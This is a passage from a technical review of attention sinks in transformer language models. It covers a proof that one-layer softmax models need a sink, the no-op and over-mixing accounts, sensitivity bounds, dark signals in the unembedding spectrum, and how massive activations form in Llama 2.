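Each input in this task is a sequence of *L* ≥ 4 tokens, each a vector with at least five coordinates. The first token is always BOS, which has a 1 in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. One other token, at a random position *j*, is the trigger and has a 1 in the second coordinate. The remaining tokens are ordinary and have a 1 in the third. The other coordinates of the trigger and the ordinary tokens hold random content, drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density. At the trigger, the model must output the average of tokens 2 through *j*. At every other position, it must output the zero vector. The loss is the largest error across all positions and all possible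 inputs.

The result for one layer is strict. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an error level η above zero such that every one-layer softmax model with a loss of at most η satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs,

$$\alpha_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all positions } i \ne j$$

A model that does the task almost perfectly puts almost all its attention on BOS at every position except the trigger. The level η depends on ε, δ, the length of the text, the number of coordinates and the distribution of the content, but not on how the model was trained.

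The proof exploits the fact that a token has the same value vector whichever position attends to it. If a token is to be useful at the trigger, its value vector must contain its content, and then only a low attention weight can keep that content out of the output elsewhere. For positions before the trigger, the argument runs as follows:

1. At position 1, BOS is the only available token, so the output is its value vector. The target there is zero, which means that this vector can be at most η long.
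2. An ordinary token right after BOS has no other tokens to cancel it. Its attention weight times its value vector can therefore be at most 2η long. Additional tokens can only lower a softmax weight, so Ran-Milo obtains a similar bound, at most 4η, for ordinary tokens at later positions.
3. Suppose that BOS often receives less than 1 − ε. Some ordinary tokens then receive at least a fixed weight γ, and their value vectors can be at most 4η/γ long. As the error η approaches zero, these vectors vanish and the model loses the content of the tokens.
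4. Among the lost tokens there are always two that differ by a fixed amount in just one content coordinate. Put first one and then the other at position 2, with the trigger at position 3. The correct averages differ by half that amount. The model's two outputs are both close to multiples of the trigger's value vector, so they cannot reproduce the difference if the coordinate points in a sufficiently different direction. Such a coordinate always exists, and the model must make an error that does not shrink with η. This contradicts the assumption.

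The proof needs one more step for positions after the trigger. A trigger at position 2 must output its own content, so its value vector has to be long, and later positions must therefore give it almost no attention. Moving the trigger to the end of the text then puts these positions before it, so the first part of the proof applies to them.

The second step also shows that averaging could not replace the sink in this task, because the output must be zero after a single ordinary token, when there is nothing yet to average.

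### Several layers, and attention without softmax

For models with *D* layers, Ran-Milo proved considerably less. If the trigger is at position 3 or later and the loss is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one ordinary position in some layer gives BOS a weight of at least 1 − ε. The theorem does not identify the layer, and all other positions could behave differently.

Its proof uses only position 2, where a head can choose between BOS and the token itself. If every layer left at least ε of the weight on the token, at least $\varepsilon^D$ of the token's contribution would reach the output, leading to the same contradiction as in the one-layer case. This establishes heavy attention to BOS from one position in one layer, which is less than a sink in the usual sense. The factor $\varepsilon^D$ also makes the required accuracy extreme in deep models. With ε = 0.1 and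 32 layers it is $10^{-32}$, though a better proof might not need such high accuracy.

Ran-Milo's experiments suggest that sinks form more widely than the multi-layer theorem guarantees. The theorem covers models with one head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward parts, but Ran-Milo trained models with several heads and residual connections on texts of 16 tokens. All four heads of a two-layer model developed strong sinks. In a model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention, while others formed clear sinks.

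To show that softmax causes the need for a sink, Ran-Milo constructed a model that solves the same task with ReLU attention. ReLU leaves positive scores unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The model divides the results by the number of tokens since BOS but does not force them to sum to one. It scores every token after BOS as 1 if the current position is the trigger, and as 0 otherwise. At the trigger, these *j* − 1 tokens each get a weight of 1/(*j* − 1), which gives exactly the required average. At every other position all weights are zero, so the output is zero. The model has zero error and never attends to BOS.

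According to Ran-Milo, the necessity proof extends beyond softmax to any attention formula in which the weights always sum to at least some positive constant and adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one. A variant whose only change is to let the weights sum to 0.5 instead of 1 would still need a sink.

### Do observed sinks serve such tasks?

The theorems show that some tasks require a sink, but not that the sinks in Llama or Qwen exist because of such tasks. To apply the theorems to a real model, one has to argue that its heads perform a similar task, and several assumptions make the artificial task harder than the real one.

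The task requires an output of almost exactly zero at every position of every input. Language models are trained on average loss, so they can tolerate a small unwanted output, or a larger one on rare texts. Nothing else in the one-layer theorem's model can correct the head, but in a real transformer, other heads and the feed-forward layers write to the same residual stream and might cancel an unwanted contribution, at least if it is predictable. The trigger also has to collect the full content of all earlier tokens, whereas a real head may need only a few features of a few tokens. Attention scores in Ran-Milo's model depend only on the tokens, while in most language models they also depend on the tokens' positions.

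Ran-Milo connects the proof to real models through two examples, the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B and the code head in Llama 2 7B. Both act under a recognizable condition and otherwise attend to the first token. No one has shown that either head computes an average of all the tokens before it. Ran-Milo expects the proof to carry over almost unchanged to tasks in which a head retrieves one marked token, which would describe the apostrophe head better. Ran-Milo has not yet worked out which tasks require sinks in general.

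Heads that are nearly always closed pose a more serious difficulty. Fu and colleagues measured how active a head is by the average of its implicit gate. In all the models they examined, a small set of heads had high averages and many others stayed close to zero. In a 2-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves, largely the same heads were active on different datasets. A head that never has anything to add does not need a sink, because its value matrix could be zero, and the trigger theorem gives no reason for such a head to have one.

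However, a head can also have a low average gate because it is useful but rarely needed. A head that responds only to apostrophes, for example, would look inactive on most datasets because apostrophes are rare. To distinguish rarely used heads from useless ones, researchers would have to search for the inputs that open each gate, as Guo and colleagues did for the Llama head.

The no-op account predicts that when a head is dormant, forcing it to attend to ordinary tokens should do more harm than deleting it. This comparison has not been made, even for a head with a known trigger. Guo and colleagues tested only deletion. When the first tokens left the cache in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, heads throughout the model had to attend elsewhere at once, and perplexity exploded. That result fits the prediction, but it doesn't show which heads depend on their sink, or whether the harm comes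 from unwanted outputs in single heads or from too much mixing across many layers.

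## The over-mixing account: a guard against blending tokens together

The no-op account concerns single heads, which need somewhere to put their attention when they have nothing to add, while the over-mixing account concerns the whole stack of layers. Every attention layer averages over tokens, so dozens of layers in a row could blend the tokens until they are nearly indistinguishable, or let the effect of a small change in one word spread through the whole text. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow this blending, because attention to a fixed token with a short value vector mixes in almost nothing. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) also considers this possible, but adds that research on sinks is too recent for definitive answers.

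### Rank collapse, representational collapse and over-squashing

Rank collapse is the most drastic form of blending. Let $x_i^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream vector at position *i* after layer ℓ, and let $\bar{x}^{(L)}$ be the average over all *n* positions after the last layer. The model's representations have collapsed to within a tolerance Δ if

$$\Big( \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| x_i^{(L)} - \bar{x}^{(L)} \big\|^2 \Big)^{1/2} < \Delta$$

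In full rank collapse, every position holds almost the same vector. Fesser and colleagues, summarising earlier theory, note that repeated attention converges to this state doubly exponentially with depth in networks without residual connections and feed-forward layers. Real transformers have both, and the residual connections carry each token's own vector forward, so full collapse occurs mostly in simplified networks.

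Representational collapse concerns only the last two positions. Take a text that ends with the same token twice, and make the part before it longer and longer. The representations collapse if at some length

$$\big\| x_n^{(L)} - x_{n-1}^{(L)} \big\| < \Delta$$

Under a causal mask, the vector at position *n* − 1 is the same whether or not another token follows. If positions *n* − 1 and *n* hold the same token and their vectors become practically equal, the model makes the same prediction after one copy of the token as after two. Rank collapse to within Δ/2 implies representational collapse to within Δ, because both vectors then lie within Δ/2 of the average, but the converse does not hold. Rank collapse occurs as depth increases, while representational collapse occurs as the text gets longer.

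The Jacobian $\partial x_j^{(L)} / \partial x_i^{(0)}$ describes how a small change in the input vector of token *i* shifts the final vector at position *j*. Over-squashing usually means that this sensitivity is too small, so one token's information gets lost among the others. Barbero and colleagues use the same measure but worry about sensitivity that is too large.

Limiting sensitivity does not necessarily prevent collapse. If a layer replaces every vector with the unweighted average of all *n* vectors, the tokens collapse completely, yet a change in one input shifts each output by only 1/*n* of that change.

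### How a sink lowers the sensitivity bound

Barbero and colleagues proved an upper bound on the sensitivity in a model with *L* layers of *H* heads:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}} \, \bar{\alpha}^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1} k_{L-2}} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{k_1 i}, \qquad \bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}_{jk} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{jk} + \delta_{jk}$$

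Each product in the sum describes one path by which a change to token *i* can reach position *j*. In every layer, the change either stays where it is or moves to a later position that attends to it. The factor $\bar{\alpha}_{jk}$ is the total attention from *j* to *k* over all heads. The term $\delta_{jk}$, which is 1 if *j* = *k* and 0 otherwise, represents the residual connection. The constant *C* bounds how much one layer's weights can magnify a change.

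The first position attends only to itself, so no path from a later token can pass through it. The more attention a head gives to a first-token sink, the less weight is left for these paths. In a model with two layers of one head each, a change in token 2 can reach position 3 by moving in the first layer and then staying, or by staying and then moving in the second. This gives a path sum of $\bar{\alpha}_{33}\bar{\alpha}_{32} + \bar{\alpha}_{32}\bar{\alpha}_{22}$. The sum is 0.94 if attention is spread evenly, and 0.11 if the first token takes 90% of the attention and the others share the rest equally.

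The effect compounds with depth. If every head gives the sink a share *s* at every later position, the path sums for all tokens except the sink add up to

$$\big( H(1-s) + 1 \big)^L$$

With one head per layer and 32 layers, this is about 4.3 billion for *s* = 0 and about 21 for *s* = 0.9. The 1 in the bracket comes from the residual connection, which a sink doesn't affect, so each token's own vector still passes through.

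The expression grows with the number of layers and heads, which is why Barbero and colleagues expect larger models to have stronger sinks. They also expect stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts, but text length does not appear in the expression. The weights in each head sum to one, so adding tokens only divides the same total among more paths. The prediction about length depends on a separate result they cite, that softmax attention cannot stay sharp as texts grow. A sink with a fixed score then loses part of its share, and *s* falls.

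### What the bound leaves out

Lowering an upper bound on sensitivity does not necessarily lower the sensitivity itself. A path sum in the billions is far above any sensitivity a working network could show, so the bound is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

The analysis also treats the attention weights as fixed. Changing a word alters the values, but it also alters the queries and keys, which determine the weights. Barbero and colleagues deliberately leave out this effect on the weights because including it would make the result very hard to interpret.

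For sink heads, the omitted effect can be large. With a null sink, the head's output is the implicit gate *G* times ordinary attention over the other tokens. The derivative of *G* with respect to the sink's score has size *G*(1 − *G*), which is about 0.02 when *G* is 0.02 but 0.25 when *G* is 0.5. Changing a single word can also open a gate completely, as an apostrophe does in the Gemma 7B head. Sinks therefore dampen changes that travel along fixed attention weights, but they also let a head respond abruptly to particular words.

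### One changed word in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues measured directly how a change in one word spreads. They gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and replaced "greatest" with "best", which kept the number of tokens the same. They then compared the two versions' vectors at every layer and position, once with BOS in front and once without. Without BOS, the change affected the representations much more, and the attention maps of the heads they show became much smoother.

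They also asked the model to add up longer and longer lists of numbers and measured how far the final vectors lay from their average. With BOS, the vectors were considerably more spread out, and the gap widened as the lists got longer. Rank collapse is defined using this distance, but the distance grows both when vectors get longer and when their directions differ more, so it does not isolate blending.

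Both tests fit the over-mixing account, but removing BOS also puts the model in conditions it wasn't trained for. The same group's packing study shows how much this can matter. Packing means joining documents and cutting the result into training texts of equal length, here 2,048 tokens. Removing BOS from the model that had always seen it in first place increased the loss by almost 5 points, taking perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. The sinks disappeared too, so over-mixing could be the cause, but so could the disruption of any other computation that relied on BOS.

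Another model in the study could attend only within a document, and BOS marked the start of each document. Training texts that began partway through a document therefore had no BOS in first position, so the model learned to handle other first tokens. Removing BOS at test time cut its sink rate from 83% to 50% but raised its loss only from 2.67 to 2.68. Half of its heads still had a sink, so this result does not show what happens without sinks.

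Gemma 7B is also an unusual model to test. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that its token vectors are very long from the start. Gemma 7B therefore sets the BOS vector apart by shortening the other tokens' vectors, rather than by lengthening the BOS vector as other models do.

Barbero and colleagues conclude from the packing study that sinks seem to always form at the first token, but Gu and colleagues found exceptions. When they put the same token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink formed there. When they replaced the first two tokens of every text with random ones, the sink rate was 14% at the second token and 2% at the first. Sinks can therefore form at positions with incoming paths. This is only a small problem for the over-mixing account, because a sink at position 3 can pass on changes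 from just two earlier tokens.

### Do larger models need stronger sinks?

In the Llama 3.1 family, the sink rate rises with model size, from 46% in the 8B model to 78% in the 405B model. Barbero and colleagues used a single family to keep the training as similar as possible, and they measured attention on the first 64 tokens of 170 varied texts. The 8B model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, the 70B model has 80 layers with 64, and the 405B model has 126 layers with 128.

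By these numbers, an average of about 17 heads per layer are not strong sinks in the 8B and 70B models, compared with about 28 in the 405B model. Since the largest model also has four times as many layers as the smallest, the stronger sinks do not come close to keeping the bound constant, though they may slow its growth. The figures fit the no-op account equally well, because a model with more heads has room for more specialised heads that rarely have anything to add.

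Other families don't show the trend clearly. Gu and colleagues compared GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 models and found that larger models tended to have more obvious sinks only in the Pythia family. Even the 14-million-parameter Pythia model had some. At the study's threshold of 0.3, LLaMA3-8B already scores 99%, which left hardly any room for an increase in that family.

When the number of heads is tested separately from model size, the results fit the bound poorly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different numbers of heads, keeping heads times dimensions per head at 4,096. The sink rate was 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions, 46.0% with 32 heads of 128, and 52.1% with 16 heads of 256. If sinks mainly compensated for the mixing done by many heads, the rate should have risen with the number of heads. It probably fell because small heads have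 too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others, which would mean that the sink rate here depends more on a head's capacity than on the network's need for protection.

### Does spreading attention blend tokens?

The over-mixing account assumes that broad attention makes tokens more alike. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* for a single attention step, including the residual connection and normalization. They treated each token's vector as a shared average plus an individual deviation. They then calculated the average cosine similarity between tokens after attention that stays on a token's own position and after attention that spreads evenly over all tokens so far.

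Whether spreading attention makes tokens more alike depends on what the head does with the vectors it reads. Suppose it subtracts half of whatever it attends to. If each token attends to itself, its vector shrinks to half its length and the angles between vectors stay the same. If attention spreads evenly over a long text, the tokens' deviations from their shared part nearly average out. The head then subtracts half of the shared part and leaves the deviations almost intact, so the tokens become less alike. If the head instead reinforces the deviations, spreading attention removes this reinforcement, and the tokens end up more alike than if each had attended to itself.

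Súkeník and colleagues then measured which case is typical in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral 7B. In most heads, similarity increased as attention became more uniform. This supports the assumption for common language models, but these models learned their weights alongside their sinks, and a model trained without sinks might have learned weights that counteract the blending.

Cosine similarity is also only one measure of blending. If a constant sink adds the same vector to every token, the tokens may point in more similar directions, but the differences between them do not change. Fesser and colleagues prove this and conclude that an attention update with few independent directions does not by itself imply collapse.

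### Compression in the middle layers

If sinks limit mixing, mixing should stop where they appear in the network. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues scored heads by the average entropy of their attention weights, which is high when attention is spread out and low when it falls on one token. In most of their models, the score dropped from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. Sinks appeared at the same depth, along with massive activations at BOS.

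They divide the network into three phases. Roughly the first fifth of the layers mix tokens broadly. The layers from there to about 85% of the depth mix little and have strong sinks. The last layers make selective changes, and many of their heads attend from each token to itself or to the previous token, which also limits mixing.

The middle phase coincides with a "compression valley", where a few directions account for almost all the variation in the token vectors. The measure is the entropy of the squared singular values of the matrix that has one token vector in each row:

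$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m, \qquad p_m = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sum_l \sigma_l^2}$$

At first sight, this looks like the very collapse that sinks should prevent. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one long vector is enough to produce it. Let *M* be the squared length of the BOS vector, *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all other token vectors, and *a* a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the others align with BOS. The largest singular value then satisfies

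$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + aR$$

If BOS has length 1,000 and 99 other tokens have length 1, a single direction accounts for at least 99.99% of the total, even if the 99 vectors are all at right angles to one another. In the middle layers of the models examined, *M* was far larger than *aR*. The valley therefore mainly reflects the length of the BOS vector and is weak evidence of whether the other tokens have blended.

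In Llama 3 8B, the researchers removed the first layer's feed-forward contribution at BOS. The BOS vector stayed at a normal length, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and no sinks formed. In some other models, the compression disappeared but the sinks persisted. Under the over-mixing account, the remaining tokens should blend more when a model loses its sinks. The experiment cannot test this prediction, since the entropy includes the BOS vector and rises just because that vector is shorter.

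Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 20,000 educational web texts through several models and compared the texts that produced the strongest sinks with those that produced the weakest. The amount of mixing in the early layers was nearly the same for both groups, but the strength of the sinks in the middle and late layers differed. If sinks guard against the over-mixing that comes with depth, they should be about equally necessary for every text, since each one passes through the same layers. The variation between texts is easier to explain if heads attend to the sink when they have little useful information to add.

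### Longer training texts and the short-range reading

Barbero and colleagues trained small models on texts of different lengths. The models formed almost no sinks with 128-token texts and many with longer ones. No model had sinks at the start of training, and sinks generally developed faster the longer the texts were, until the rate levelled off. This is the best evidence for a link between sinks and long contexts, because the researchers deliberately varied the length.

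Gu and colleagues found that no sink emerged at the first token when each position could attend only to a small window of recent tokens. A small window reduces mixing, but it also hides the first token from most positions, so the experiment cannot show which effect prevented the sink.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues came to a different view of context length with their 7-billion-parameter models. They varied which positions in the text counted towards the training loss:

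| Positions that count in the loss | Perplexity | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% |

The sink rate hardly changes across the first three rows, although the maximum length grows sixteenfold. It falls sharply only when the early positions no longer count. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks are a by-product of training on short contexts. They also observe that sink heads mostly attend to tokens near the query, and they interpret the sink as helping these heads ignore distant text and concentrate on local sentence structure.

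This seems to contradict the over-mixing account, which predicts that long-context training needs sinks most. But the lower half of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers measured every sink rate on texts of 64 tokens, and the models in the last four rows received no training signal for their predictions at those positions. A low rate there does not show that heads at position 3,000 lack a sink. These models also kept their massive activations, which were up to eleven times as large as in the standard model.

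Another difficulty for the short-range reading is that a null sink cannot make a head prefer nearby tokens. It multiplies the contribution of every other token by the same factor, the implicit gate, so the preference has to come from the attention scores. The sink can suppress the head's output when no nearby token matches, so that distant tokens do not receive the attention by default. Seen this way, the short-range reading is the no-op account applied to heads that attend to nearby tokens.

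The upper half of the table is harder to reconcile with the results of Barbero and colleagues, because a sink rate of 42% with 256-token texts is far from "almost none" with 128-token texts. The larger models had about sixty times as many parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 5 billion. Gu and colleagues found that sinks emerge only after enough effective training, so the small short-context models may not have reached that point. Barbero and colleagues also suspect that longer training would make the sinks sharper. Training a model on 128-token texts with a much larger budget would show whether this explains the difference.

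### A rival to the no-op account, or its purpose?

The no-op account describes what a head does at a position where it has nothing to add, while the over-mixing account suggests why a deep network might benefit when many heads add nothing. A head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream also mixes almost nothing into it, so both accounts can hold for the same head. They compete only if sinks are supposed to exist because they protect against repeated mixing.

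One-layer models are evidence against that stronger claim, because they form sinks even though they can't average tokens repeatedly across layers. The small transformer that learned the Bigram-Backcopy task formed a sink with only one layer, and Ran-Milo proved that one-layer softmax models need a sink for the trigger task. One layer can still add unwanted content to a token, but a sink that prevents this is just a no-op. Depth may be an additional cause of sinks in larger models.

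Short-context models, however, are hard to explain with the no-op account alone. Softmax forces a head to attend somewhere in a text of 128 tokens just as it does in a text of 2,048, so we would expect sinks in both. Barbero and colleagues found hardly any in the short-context models. Yet Ran-Milo's models formed strong sinks on texts of only 16 tokens, because their task required an output of zero at most positions. Perhaps the 128-token models had few heads that needed to output nothing, or perhaps later layers could cancel what those heads added. The pressure to form a sink may also be too weak on short texts to show after 5 billion tokens of training. The no-op account needs one of these additions to explain the result, and nobody has tested them.

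Diagonal attention, in which each token attends only to itself, separates the accounts more clearly. It prevents mixing as well as a sink does, because it moves no information between tokens, but it still adds something to the residual stream. Súkeník and colleagues find that it is common in trained transformers, but less common than sinks.

They give two reasons why sinks have the advantage over diagonal attention. Under mild conditions, which they checked in trained models, a head's output is zero exactly when the head attends to a sink, so diagonal attention cannot replace a sink where the head must output zero. Where the head only has to avoid mixing tokens, both patterns work, but for a wide range of settings a sink requires smaller weights. Standard training penalizes large weights, so it favours the sink. The second reason explains why sinks are common without assuming that they prevent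 over-mixing better than diagonal attention does.

An experiment along these lines could measure how much each account explains. It would train models that differ only in their number of layers, preventing heads from using sinks but letting each token attend to itself. If these models predicted as well as standard ones, avoiding mixing would be enough, and the ability to output nothing would not matter much. If they predicted worse by the same amount at every depth, heads would need a way to output nothing, as the no-op account holds. If the gap widened with depth, it would show that deep networks need heads that can output nothing for more than preventing the exchange of information between tokens.

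## Dark signals and how a model marks a sink token

The no-op and over-mixing accounts offer reasons a sink might be useful, but they don't explain how attention heads identify one. A head computes its scores from the residual stream, so the vector at the sink's position must differ from those of ordinary tokens in a way that many heads can use. In several language models, an early feed-forward block creates this difference by writing a vector with a very large norm at the first position, where it stays through most of the network. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found that this vector in Llama 2 lies almost entirely in directions that hardly affect the vocabulary scores.

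### Directions that hardly move the vocabulary scores

Singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ sorts the directions of the residual stream by how strongly they affect the vocabulary scores. With *h* for the final residual stream vector after rescaling,

$$W_U = \sum_m \sigma_m u_m v_m^\top, \qquad \|W_U h\|^2 = \sum_m \sigma_m^2 \, (v_m \cdot h)^2$$

The vectors $v_m$ are orthogonal directions in the residual stream. A step along $v_m$ raises some vocabulary scores and lowers others in a fixed pattern $u_m$, and the singular value $\sigma_m$ is the strength of that effect. A signal along a direction with a singular value of 0.1 has to be 100 times as long as one along a direction with a singular value of 10 to change the scores by the same amount.

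The residual stream of Llama 2 13B has 5,120 dimensions. One singular value is much larger than the rest, and its direction mostly reflects how frequent a token is. The remaining values form a long tail that drops off only at the end. Cancedda divides the directions into 20 bands of 256 and calls the band with the smallest singular values the dark subspace. The name refers to dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly.

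Researchers often use the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, to examine what a model has computed partway through the network. They take the residual stream after some layer, apply the unembedding matrix as if that layer were the last, and look at the highest-scoring tokens. If "Paris" scores highest at layer 20 for a sentence about the capital of France, they conclude that the model has computed the answer by then. A dark signal barely changes the list of tokens, even when it has a large norm and later layers depend on it.

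A small effect on the scores can still change a prediction. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, replaced the dark part of the final vector with its average in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. This moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

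This is because most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to any one prediction. After "She poured the milk into the", the choice may be between "cup" and "glass", and a small change in the difference between their scores can decide it. Xu found that a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates lies in the dark directions. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. The effect concerns only the final vector, whereas the long vector at the first position of Llama 2 is gone by the last layer.

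### Filtering Llama 2

Cancedda first examined the weights and found feed-forward blocks and attention heads that can write mostly into the dark subspace. Possibly these components were useless, and training had diverted their output to where it does no harm, or the model might store information about the whole text there so that it doesn't interfere with predicting the next token.

Cancedda tested whether the signals matter by removing them with spectral filters, which keep the part of a vector that lies in chosen bands and delete the rest. To see how much the model had relied on the deleted part, Cancedda measured its loss on 405 English web texts, about 13,000 tokens in total, and compared the results with those from filters that removed the same number of random directions.

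Cancedda filtered the output of one feed-forward block at a time in the 13B model and found that the blocks in layers 0 and 3 mattered far more than all others. The layer-0 block works mostly through directions that affect the vocabulary scores. But with the layer-3 block, the loss stayed poor until the filter let the last 5% of directions through.

The length of the BOS vector explains why. The feed-forward block in layer 3 adds a very long and almost completely dark vector at the BOS position. The vector stays there until the last few layers, where feed-forward blocks and attention heads erase it and replace it with a prediction of how a text begins. In the 7B model, the feed-forward block in layer 1 adds the corresponding vector. The 70B model builds it in two steps, in layers 2 and 8.

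Deleting a random 5% of the directions removes about 5% of a vector's squared length, while deleting the dark band removes nearly all of the long BOS vector. The greater damage from deleting the dark band therefore shows that the BOS vector lies in the dark subspace, but not that the model would perform worse with an equally long vector in other directions.

### Exchanging signals while BOS stays intact

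Filtering the whole residual stream removes dark signals from every token, so it cannot show which tokens depend on them. Cancedda therefore swapped the part the filter would remove at each position with the corresponding part from the same position and layer in another text. BOS has the same vector in every text, so the swap changed only the other positions.

The loss did not drop sharply once the last 5% of directions was spared from the exchange, which suggests that ordinary tokens do not keep important information in the dark subspace. When Cancedda deleted signals only at BOS, sparing the last 5% did make the loss drop sharply. Cancedda concluded that the main function of the dark subspace is to make the attention sink possible.

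Another filter kept the dark band and deleted some of the bands just above it. Applied after layer 12, it removed 25% of the residual stream's directions and raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. Perplexity rose from about 11.8 to 15.5, a noticeable increase but a modest one given how many directions were removed.

Cancedda also had the filtered 13B model continue a text about bear-watching flights in Alaska. With dark signals removed after layer 3, it produced strings of letters such as "the E, the S". With the sink-preserving filter, it wrote a coherent paragraph about grizzly bears. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens, which would fit both the no-op and over-mixing accounts. But random filtering at the same layer also made the text repetitive, so the example is weak evidence for this explanation.

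In these experiments, the dark signal causes the sink. Nothing in them suggests that the sink stores information about the prompt. A sink at BOS could not do so, because the BOS vector is the same for every text, and the exchange experiment did not support Cancedda's initial idea that other tokens keep global information in the dark subspace.

### Dark signals at other tokens

Some later tokens in Llama 2 13B also receive attention from many positions and show up as vertical bars in attention maps. Cancedda wondered whether they were additional sinks, and selected the combinations of token and layer with high average attention and low variance, about 12,000 of 405,000. From about layer 13 on, the dark part of these tokens' vectors grew considerably relative to the rest. Across all tokens, the average ratio of the dark part's length to the rest's stayed below 0.75 in every layer.

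However, their vectors were nearly at right angles to the BOS vector, so if they are sinks, they are marked differently. Cancedda considers the result inconclusive. The threshold for average attention was only 0.018, far below what BOS receives. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations in this model only at the starting token, so the bars are unlikely to arise in the same way as the main sink.

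Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) later reached a different conclusion about ordinary tokens in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, which studied Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of Llama 2. They gave the models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, a pattern a language model can normally continue almost without error. They then swapped the dark parts of the tokens' vectors between sequences, in four neighbouring layers at a time, but left the BOS vector unchanged. Copying accuracy fell by up to 95% in Qwen3-8B and by less in the Llama model.

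They also asked questions about passages containing a false statement, where the model had to follow the passage rather than its own knowledge. Other questions had no passage and tested only that knowledge. This time they shuffled the dark parts between positions within a text, in layers 20 to 23. As a control, they shuffled signals from the middle of the spectrum, using enough directions to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. The table shows the share of questions for which Qwen3-8B gave the expected answer a higher probability than the alternative.

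| Question set | Unchanged | Dark signals shuffled | Middle signals shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (with passage) | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| ConflictQA (with passage) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Cities (no passage) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Sports (no passage) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Celebrity (no passage) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

In Qwen3-8B, dark signals at ordinary tokens evidently help the model use its context. The effect was similar but milder in the Llama model, whose scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65 on NQ-Swap and from 0.96 to 0.92 on ConflictQA. Strengthening the dark part made both models follow the passage more often, up to a point, and weakening it made them follow the passage less often.

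Kuleshova and colleagues present this as contrary to the idea that the dark subspace exists mainly for sinks. The measurements are easier to reconcile. Cancedda's exchange experiment measured average loss on ordinary web text, and Kuleshova's group also found that their exchanges barely changed this loss in most layers. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on precise copying from the context, so average loss can change little even when copying is impaired. Because Kuleshova and colleagues deliberately left BOS unchanged, they did not test whether the sinks of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 depend on dark signals as those of Llama 2 do.

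### How a feed-forward block makes a massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the same event in Llama 2 without using the unembedding matrix. They identified the blocks that create massive activations, which they call step-up blocks, as block 4 in the 7B model and block 8 in the 13B model. They number attention and feed-forward blocks consecutively from one, so these are the feed-forward blocks of layers 1 and 3 in Cancedda's numbering, where Cancedda found the dark vector.

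The two studies' findings also match at the end of the network. In the 13B model, blocks 78 and 79, a feed-forward and an attention block in the last two layers, remove the massive activations by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign. A few coordinates supply almost all of the vector's length, and almost all of that length is dark. The two studies therefore almost certainly describe the same vector, one by its coordinates and the other by its effect on the vocabulary scores.

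A feed-forward block in Llama computes two lists of numbers from its input, passes one list through a nonlinear function, multiplies the lists entry by entry and mixes the products. For the tokens that develop massive activations, the nonlinear function changes almost nothing. Each output coordinate is then a sum of products of two linear functions of the input, and for the coordinates with massive activations, one term dominates:

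$$F_k(\tilde{h}) \approx \lambda_k \, (s \cdot \tilde{h})^2$$

Here $\tilde{h}$ is the normalized input, *s* is a direction of length 1, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number for a few coordinates *k*. The block squares the match between $\tilde{h}$ and *s*, so doubling the match quadruples the output. In Llama 2 7B, normalization gives $\tilde{h}$ a length of about 64. A token pointing exactly along *s* gets an output of about 4,096 times $\lambda_k$, while a token pointing in a random direction gets about $\lambda_k$ on average.

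The affected coordinates all have nearly the same direction *s*, which explains why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. It also explains why so few tokens have massive activations, since most tokens are barely aligned with *s*.

The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies a fixed linear map to its vector, and this map turns nearly every token's vector to match *s*. The few exceptions are mostly rare characters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the embeddings of these characters were close to their initial values, probably because training rarely updated them. Full stops and line breaks also come to match *s* because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, nearly as the first token does.

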